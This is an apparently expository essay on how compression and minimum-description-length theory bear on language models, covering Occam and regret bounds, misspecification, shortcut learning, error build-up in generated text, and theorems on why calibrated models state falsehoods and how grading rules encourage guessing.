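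When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass. After that, the penalty for description length grew faster than the training loss fell, so the bound predicts gradual overfitting. But their guarantee covers the student, not the ordinarily trained teacher. Computing the code length also requires a special training run, so the method can't be applied directly to a finished model.

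*Bound to Disagree*, published in 2026, certifies a model's error rate through a simpler surrogate model. If the surrogate is wrong on at most 14% of cases and the two models disagree on 3%, the original is wrong on at most 17%. In classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the surrogate for DistilBERT, a small language model, had a certified error rate of 14.4%, and the surrogate for GPT-2 had one of 25.1%.

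Two other papers from 2026 give guarantees for narrower tasks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes only the change that further training makes to a pretrained model. The pretrained weights then add nothing to the description length, as long as the examples used for the bound did not influence them. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* studies models that grade answers. Its bound is equivalent to one based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between error rates, the kind that gave 17.8% instead of 24.2% in the example above.

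For measuring how often a finished model errs, a test set gives a better guarantee than an Occam bound. The model is fixed before the test, so the guarantee doesn't depend on its description length. With 10,000 new examples, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most 1.5 percentage points, with 99% confidence. Occam bounds are more useful for explaining why good performance on the training data can carry over to other data from the same source.

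### Prequential regret and what a network has learned

The prequential estimate of a network's description length is the area between its loss curve and its final loss. There was no proof that this estimate bounds anything until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* gave one that holds under certain conditions. The paper defines regret as the prequential code length of the training labels minus their code length under the final network.

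Assume that training involves no randomness. Let p(y) be the probability of the training labels y, given the inputs, and let t(θ) be the probability that training would end at weights θ if the source generated the labels afresh. By Bayes' rule, someone who knew only the inputs and θ would give the actual labels probability p(y)/t(θ). The theorem assumes that the trained network gives them at least this probability. Taking logarithms and rearranging yields

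regret ≥ log₂(1/t(θ)) + [L_preq(y) − log₂(1/p(y))].

The bracketed term is the length of the prequential code minus the length of the source's own code, and its expected value is never negative. The expected regret is therefore at least the expected value of log₂(1/t(θ)), the length of a code for the trained weights.

The paper then derives a bound on test errors when a fixed pool of examples is split at random into a training set and a test set. As stated, this bound excludes nothing. The proof has to encode the split as well as the weights, so the bound rules out only outcomes less probable than δ/2 divided by the number of possible splits. No outcome is that improbable, because each split has a probability of one divided by that number. Even a model that gets every test answer wrong satisfies the bound. The version for randomised training also has to encode the split, so it excludes nothing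 either.

The experimental evidence is stronger. Across 540 image-recognition networks trained on CIFAR-10, regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance, measured by either loss or errors. For an earlier estimate of the information in the weights, the correlation was only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for errors. Regret's correlations were similarly high across 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, excluding three that had barely learned the training data and had negative regret.

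It is unclear whether the result extends to text, and the paper leaves that question to future work. The theorem assumes that the network encodes the training data in fewer bits than the true source would need, and that the saving is at least as large as the information in the weights. A network that has nearly memorised noisy labels can meet this condition, but a language model trained on its corpus for a single pass normally can't, because its loss is still above the entropy of the text.

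### The architecture as a prior

How can a network with more weights than training examples have a short description at all? Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, answer that many different settings of the weights produce nearly the same predictions. They study a Bayesian mixture with a nearly uniform prior over the weights. Let G be the set of settings whose divergence from the true source is at most ε² bits per token, and w(G) its share of the prior. Keeping only this part of the mixture gives

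expected redundancy over n tokens ≤ n · ε² + log₂(1/w(G)).

The size of the whole network doesn't appear in the bound. Suppose a network has a million 16-bit weights, but predicts well whenever 1,000 of them have certain values, whatever the others are. The good settings then make up 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ of all settings, so the second term is 16,000 bits instead of 16 million.

On this account, the architecture acts as a prior over predictors, and a simple predictor is one that many settings of the weights produce. Predictors have roughly equal shares of the weight settings in a linear model but enormously different shares in a deep network, so a mixture over the deep network's settings can learn a simple source quickly and still learn a complex one with enough data.

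The bound assumes that the true source is in the class, and it applies to a mixture of networks, not to a single trained one. Feder and colleagues suggest approximating the mixture by training several networks with noisy gradient descent and averaging their predictions. They also say that modern architectures suit naturally occurring data, but the bound does not prove this. To prove it for text, someone would have to show that good predictors occupy a large share of the weight space.

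### Short in which language?

The length of a model's description depends on the language, and for any rule, someone could design a language that describes it in one bit. If a rule takes 100 bits in one language and 1,000 in another, the Occam bound on its error rate in the earlier example is 7.4% in the first and 69.8% in the second. Both bounds are true, and the rule's error rate is the same in either language.

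The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg raised a deeper objection in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016). Defenders of Solomonoff's mixture argue that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth, because the mixture prefers short programs and its predictions converge to the truth for every computable source. Sterkenburg replies that the convergence comes from assuming that the source is computable, not from preferring simple sources. The same predictors can be written as Bayesian mixtures over all computable sources, and such a mixture converges for any source with a positive weight, however the rest of the weight is distributed.

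One reply is that weights still matter when data are limited, because the mixture's code can be up to log₂(1/w) bits longer than that of a source with weight w. This explains why a good choice of weights helps, but not why short programs should get the large ones. Sterkenburg later defended a more modest argument from statistical learning theory. A smaller class of models has better guarantees, which is a reason to prefer it, but only for someone with grounds to think it contains a good model.

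This criticism doesn't undermine the Occam bound, because the bound doesn't depend on the world being simple. If no short rule fits the data, the bound is too large to guarantee anything. If a short rule does fit, in a language chosen beforehand, the guarantee holds whatever the reason for the fit. The weak point for language models is the requirement to choose the language beforehand. Researchers usually count only the bits needed to describe the weights once the architecture is known. Choosing among 1,000 architectures on a fixed list adds only 10 bits, but nobody has a list of all the designs that years of experiments on similar text have eliminated.

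### When every model is wrong

Neither the Occam bound nor the regret bound for Bayesian mixtures requires a true model in the class. But MDL and Bayesian inference can settle on a poor model, and Grünwald and Roos review the evidence for this. In 2007, Peter Grünwald and John Langford constructed an infinite collection of models in which MDL keeps selecting a suboptimal one, no matter how much data it is given. In 2017, Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found the same problem in ordinary linear regression. With finitely many models, MDL eventually selects the best one, but it may choose very bad ones even with fairly large samples. Rianne de Heide also found the problem in some real datasets.

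When a text comes from a known source, any competing code fixed in advance has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ of beating the source's own code by k bits or more. This guarantee does not extend to a model that is merely the best in its class. Suppose that each token is independently *a* with probability 0.6 and otherwise *b*, but the class contains only two models, which give *a* probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The first model is closer to the source. If it were the source, the second would save at least 12 bits on a text of 20 tokens with a probability of at most 1 in 4,096. The second model actually saves that much whenever 13 or more tokens are *b*, which happens in 2.1% of texts, about 86 times that bound.

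With only two coins, more data soon correct such a mistake. In an infinite class, there may always be some poor model that is predicting well by chance. Even then, the mixture's total loss stays within its bound, because an average of wrong models can predict better than any one of them. The danger is greatest for someone who relies on a single model with a high posterior weight.

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to raise each likelihood to a power η, usually below 1, before applying Bayes' rule:

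new weight ∝ w(θ) · p_θ(x)^η.

The number η acts as a learning rate, since a smaller value makes each observation count for less. In the coin example, the protection holds again if the expected value of (p₀.₂/p₀.₈)^η for one token is at most 1. This expected value is 0.6 · 4^(−η) + 0.4 · 4^η, so η must be at most 0.29. A 12-bit advantage then counts as about 3.5 bits, and the probability of such an advantage arising by chance is at most 9%.

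The disadvantage is slower learning. At η = 0.29, reaching the same posterior odds takes about three and a half times as much evidence, even if the class contains the source. Standard Bayesian or MDL methods cannot learn η from the data, but Grünwald developed a separate procedure that can, the Safe Bayesian algorithm.

### When the new data come from elsewhere

The Occam bounds above apply only to data from the same source as the training data. The shortest total description can be a poor guide to performance on data from other sources, as in Marty and colleagues' experiments with colour, digit shape and watermarks. In their analysis, a model that takes L bits to describe and loses D bits per label has an expected total description length of L + N · D bits for N labels, excluding the unavoidable entropy.

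Suppose there are three candidates:

| Model | Description, bits | Loss per label above the entropy, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.20 |
| Reliable rule | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Rule with clues specific to the training conditions | 5,000 | 0.01 |

The reliable rule gives the shortest total description length only between 6,000 and 100,000 labels. With fewer labels, MDL selects the shortcut, and with more, it selects the rule that depends on the training conditions. Either of these last two rules may fail when those conditions change.

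Yang and colleagues show a similar failure in Transformers that evaluate arithmetic expressions step by step. One model read the entire written calculation, while the other, a recursive model, solved each subproblem in a separate context and passed on only the answer. The Occam bounds for the two models differ by at most a constant factor, apart from small terms. Both were almost perfect on calculations no longer than those in training. The table gives their accuracy on longer ones. Every answer is a single digit, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

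| Length relative to the training limit | Full calculation visible | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

A model given the whole calculation can use clues that work only in the training data, such as copying a number that happens to equal the answer. Yang and colleagues prove that if such a shortcut has a shorter description than any rule that uses only the subproblem, a model that uses the shortcut will get some familiar subproblem wrong when the surrounding text changes. The recursive model is not given the surrounding text, so it cannot learn these shortcuts. Its accuracy fell only on the longest calculations, where some subproblems were longer than any it had trained on.

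## What low log loss guarantees about generated text

MDL scores a model by the probability it gives to text that already exists. To write new text, a generator draws a token from the model's distribution, adds it to the context and repeats. Each possible text then appears with the probability the model assigns to it, so a model identical to the source would generate text with the same distribution as the source. Real models have a somewhat higher log loss than the source, and their samples can differ from real text by much more than one would expect from the small difference in loss.

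### From excess bits to detectable differences

Let p be the source and q the model. The total variation distance TV(p, q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of texts. Pinsker's inequality limits it in terms of the divergence over whole texts, measured in bits:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(D(p‖q) · ln 2 / 2).

Suppose a judge sees one text, which is equally likely to be real or generated. The best possible judge guesses correctly with probability ½ + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated texts. If the model's average log loss is 0.01 bits per text higher than the source's, TV is at most 0.059, so the judge is right at most 52.9% of the time. The probability that a text has any given property also differs by at most 0.059 between real and generated texts. For example, if 2% of real texts contain an insult,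 at most 7.9% of generated ones do.

Goldberg and colleagues point out that the reverse does not hold, since a small total variation distance does not bound the divergence. A model that gives probability zero to one real text in a million can generate excellent samples, but its expected code length is infinite.

Developers usually measure loss per token, but the guarantee depends on the total excess loss over the whole text, so it weakens as texts get longer. An excess of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10 bits over 1,000 tokens. Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound of 1.86 on the total variation distance, which is uninformative because that distance can never exceed 1. At this rate, the bound exceeds 1 for any text longer than 288 tokens.

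The samples can actually differ this much. If the source is a fair coin and the model gives *a* a probability of 0.559, the excess loss is about 0.01 bits per token, or 10 bits over 1,000 tokens. A judge who counts the *a*'s in 1,000 tokens can tell real texts from generated ones about 97% of the time. Few readers would mind a slight surplus of *a*'s, but an excess of 10 bits is also compatible with far worse samples.

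### A model that mostly writes rubbish

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, discuss a mixture that separates log loss from sample quality. With probability 1 − r, the model draws a whole document from a good distribution g, and otherwise it draws one from a rubbish distribution u:

q(x) = (1 − r) · g(x) + r · u(x).

By the regret bound for Bayesian mixtures, the code for any document is at most log₂(1/(1 − r)) bits longer than the good model's.

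| Share of rubbish documents | Maximum extra bits per document | Maximum extra bits per token, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0145 | 0.0000145 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 99% | 6.64 | 0.00664 |

If the good model needs 2.87 bits per token, the model that writes 99% rubbish has a loss at most 0.23% higher on documents of 1,000 tokens. If the model writes only 1% rubbish, Pinsker's inequality shows that its total variation distance from the good model is at most 7.1%, while the true distance is at most 1%.

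Log loss is insensitive to the rubbish because it averages over real documents, so the rubbish matters only through the probability it takes away from them. The opposite divergence, D(q‖p), averages over generated documents and is infinite if the model can generate a document the source never produces. But computing it requires the source's probabilities, which nobody knows for human writing.

If the model instead has a 1% chance of producing a random token at each step, the extra loss is at most 0.0145 bits per token, or 14.5 bits over 1,000 tokens. A document of that length would contain ten random tokens on average, and only about one in 23,000 such documents would contain none.

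Prompts can remove much of the document-level problem. Theis and colleagues show that conditioning on real data shifts the mixture's weight towards its good component. Suppose the model that writes 99% rubbish draws its rubbish at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the prompt is a single real token that the good component encodes in 3 bits and the rubbish component in 15.6. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the rubbish component falls from 99% to 1.6%, and a few more real tokens make it negligible. A prompt does not shift weight away from a component that writes fluent falsehoods if that component predicts the prompt as well as the good one does.

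Good samples do not imply a low loss either. A model that stores a million real documents and repeats one at random produces flawless text, but it gives every new document probability zero. Mixing in a good model with 1% weight makes the code for any document at most 6.64 bits longer than the good model's, yet 99% of the samples are still copies. Neither sample quality nor log loss would reveal that most of the output is copied.

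### How errors build up over long outputs

During training, a language model reads real text as context. When it generates text, it reads its own output, so one odd token can make the following tokens worse. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* by comparing a model's loss on real text with the entropy of its own long outputs. The two would be equal if the model matched the source. GPT-2's loss was 4.57 bits per token and the entropy of its outputs was 5.94, which correspond to perplexities of 23.7 and 61.2.

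A model can have a low loss on real text and still generate text with much higher entropy. If half of a model's documents consist of random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and the other half have an entropy of 3 bits per token, the average entropy is about 9.3 bits per token. Including the random documents adds at most one bit to the code length of a real document. Braverman and colleagues' general bound on the gap between entropy and loss grows with the square root of the text's length and becomes uninformative once the total excess loss reaches about one bit.

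Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether scale solves the problem. Models with up to about 70 billion weights continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs, with samples of up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, the models' loss on real text stayed constant or fell slightly, but the entropy of their own outputs rose. The gap between entropy and loss shrank roughly in proportion to model size to the power −0.05 for articles and stories, and −0.3 for programs. At those rates, reducing the gap tenfold would take a model about 10²⁰ times as large for articles and stories, and about 2,000 times as large for programs.

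Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified generator that derails whenever it produces a token that appeared only once in training. If a token's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α, the probability of producing such a token falls as m^(1/α − 1) for m training tokens. In prose α is close to 1, so more data barely reduces this probability, while in code α is about 1.5 and the probability falls as m^(−1/3). The fitted exponents roughly agree with these predictions, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship. The newer model families also improved faster with model size than the older ones, perhaps because their training data changed.

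Theory attributes part of the problem to misspecification. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, start from a result that Dylan Foster and others published in 2024. It uses the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√p(x) − √q(x))² over all texts. Suppose that a class of M models contains the source, that the n training texts are independent, and that training finds the model with the lowest log loss. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance between this model and the source is at most

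2 ln(M/δ) / n.

The bound does not depend on the length of the texts. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models, a million texts and δ = 1%, the Hellinger distance is at most 0.037. If texts are scored from 0 to 1 by any criterion, the model's average score is then at most 0.037 below the source's, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 100,000. The guarantee from Pinsker's inequality weakened with length because the excess per token stayed fixed. This bound applies to whole texts and tightens as the number of texts grows.

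The guarantee fails if the source lies outside the class. Suppose one text in 1,000 is of an unusual kind and the class has two members. Model A matches ordinary texts exactly but has an excess log loss of 12 bits per token on unusual ones, which averages 0.012 bits per token overall. Model B has an excess of 0.01 bits per token on every text, so training on log loss selects B. If B's errors resemble those of the coin with probability 0.559, a judge can recognise its 1,000-token texts about 97% of the time, whereas A differs from the source only by leaving out the one text in 1,000 that is unusual.

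Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when all the models' probabilities are well behaved. If the best model in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the source, the model selected by log loss can have a squared distance on the order of ε²H on texts of H tokens, up to a constant limit. Every method that minimises a sum of token-by-token losses has the same worst-case dependence on H. A different estimator avoids this dependence, but it requires an impractical optimisation over pairs of models. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can avoid substantial growth in the error with length for a simple class of models that are linear in fixed features. These are worst-case results, so they do not predict how quickly a particular language model will deteriorate.

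### Turning a compressor into a generator

The link between compression and generation is closest for monotone compressors, which preserve alphabetical order. Mazor and colleagues construct a generator from any efficient compressor of this kind that uses a prefix code:

1. Toss enough coins to fill the longest possible codeword.
2. Decode the first part of the resulting bit string that is a valid codeword.
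3. If no part is valid, output the next text in alphabetical order, or the last text if there is none.

A codeword of L bits has probability at least 2^(−L), so the generator's log loss on a text never exceeds the length of its codeword. Because the compressor preserves order, the bit strings that produce texts with a given beginning form a single block. Two binary searches find the ends of this block, and comparing block sizes gives the next-token probabilities. All tokens come from one distribution over whole texts, so the construction does not add a new error at each step.

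Arithmetic coding adds at most 2 bits per text, so language modelling and monotone compression are equivalent to within 2 bits. This overhead is negligible when storing a long document, but it matters for sampling. A divergence of 2 bits allows a total variation distance of up to 0.83, at which a judge could correctly identify a text's source 92% of the time. The equivalence therefore does not by itself guarantee that a perfect generator will still be perfect after conversion to a compressor and back.

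Goldberg and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima that does not require order to be preserved. For each source, an efficient generator that predicts one symbol at a time exists exactly when the source's texts have short prequential descriptions under a polynomial time limit. The equivalence covers only a constant level of accuracy. If the next-symbol distributions are wrong by 1% on average, the errors over 1,000 symbols can add up to 10, so the result guarantees nothing about whole texts. Greater accuracy quickly makes the construction infeasible, because for an error of ε, its running time is the text's length raised to a power that grows as 1/ε. The theory also uses idealised measures of description length and does not yet give guarantees for particular language models.

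### Why good predictors make false statements

Suppose a corpus states many people's birthdays, and a fifth of all future birthday statements will concern people the corpus does not mention. Without other information, the best prediction for a new person gives each date a probability of 1/365, for a log loss of 8.51 bits. Sampling from this distribution produces a false birthday in 364 of 365 cases. A model that always generated the same date would be no more accurate, and its log loss would be infinite.

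Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this idea into a theorem. The share of training facts that appear exactly once estimates how often the next fact will be new. They show that, with high probability,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms.

A model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it generates with any given probability have that same average frequency in real text. The theorem assumes that the training texts are independent and true, that each contains at most one fact, and that the model generates without a prompt. It also assumes that plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts and that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

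*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to prompts and to answers such as "I don't know". It compares generation with a classification task in which half the examples are valid statements and half are random errors. A language model can serve as the classifier by accepting every statement whose probability exceeds a threshold. The model's rate of generating errors is at least twice its misclassification rate, minus some small terms and a term for miscalibration. A well-calibrated model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore often generate false ones.

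Here miscalibration means the difference between the share of real texts and the share of generated texts whose probability exceeds the threshold. Minimising log loss tends to remove it. If the shares differ, multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a suitable constant and renormalising would lower the loss. So if a model can be adjusted this way, its loss is not at a minimum until the shares are equal.

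If 20% of 100 million training examples about birthdays appear only once, the 2025 theorem implies that a calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient calibrated algorithm can keep the rate at or below about 20.1%, so the lower bound is nearly exact for this idealised problem. The bound is consistent with Pinsker's inequality because even the best learner remains far from the source. A source that always gives the correct birthdays for new people needs 8.51 fewer bits than the learner on a fifth of the statements, or 1.70 fewer on average.

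The assumption about unseen statements is the easiest to challenge. Someone who reads that two people are twins and learns one twin's birthday can infer the other's, so some unseen statements are much more likely to be true than others. Kalai and Vempala restrict their claim to arbitrary facts that can't be inferred in this way. Their argument gives no statistical reason to expect errors in arithmetic, in references that appear many times in the corpus, or in summaries of a document the model can consult.

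Kalai and colleagues also deny that all language models must make false statements. A system that answers from a fixed database, uses a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" need not make any. It would predict ordinary text poorly, though, because people write "I don't know" much less often. The theorem therefore describes a conflict between calibrated prediction and truthful generation, and developers can give up some calibration.

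Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show under similar assumptions that any model which gives probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, sometimes generate false ones. If one unseen statement in a million is true and the model cannot tell which, on average only a millionth of the probability it gives to unseen statements falls on true ones. A larger corpus does not help unless the model also stops generating unseen statements. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework defines truth only by what the source of the documents can produce, so a true statement that this source would never write counts as false.

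### Sampling rules and later training

Most deployed systems sample from a modified version of the distribution used to compute the code length. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability such as 95%, and rescales their probabilities. If the model is accurate, up to one in 20 tokens of real text is discarded. Discarded tokens have probability zero, so almost any long real text has an infinite code length under the modified distribution, even if the samples have improved. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of a random token at each step, the noise adds only 0.0000002 to the probability of each of the 50,000 possible tokens, so discarding improbable tokens removes almost all of it.

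Sampling rules can also change how often a model makes false statements. Suppose 10% of answers about unknown birthdays in a corpus are "I don't know", and the rest are spread evenly over 365 dates. A calibrated model that samples from this distribution gives a false date 89.8% of the time. A rule that always selects the most probable answer gives "I don't know" every time, because each date has a probability of only 0.25%. If the rule had to select a date, it would give everyone the same one and be wrong in 364 of 365 cases.

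These rules reduce variety as well as errors. Braverman and colleagues prove that raising the probability of each whole text to a suitable power and renormalising can match entropy to log loss without increasing the loss. This differs from changing the temperature at each token, and it requires a sum over all possible texts. Cao and colleagues prove that an efficient procedure can achieve nearly the same result by accounting for the expected entropy of what follows each token. But it needs an accurate predictor of that entropy, and they consider the procedure impractical.

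Cao and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in instruction tuning, which lowered the entropy of generated text but raised the log loss on human text. The largest tuned models had too little entropy. Reinforcement learning can also weaken calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, but the match was much poorer after reinforcement learning.

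How later training affects false statements depends on what it rewards. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under this grading, guessing an unknown birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so the same guess loses almost 9 points on average.

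Training a model to abstain can reduce false answers, but it also leaves more questions unanswered. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) used a model's own average log-probability to choose which questions to train it to abstain on. In tests, models with one to eight billion weights made about seven useful abstentions for each one that replaced a correct answer. In a comparison where the models answered only about 15% to 50% of the questions, the method performed about as well as one that needed labelled answers.
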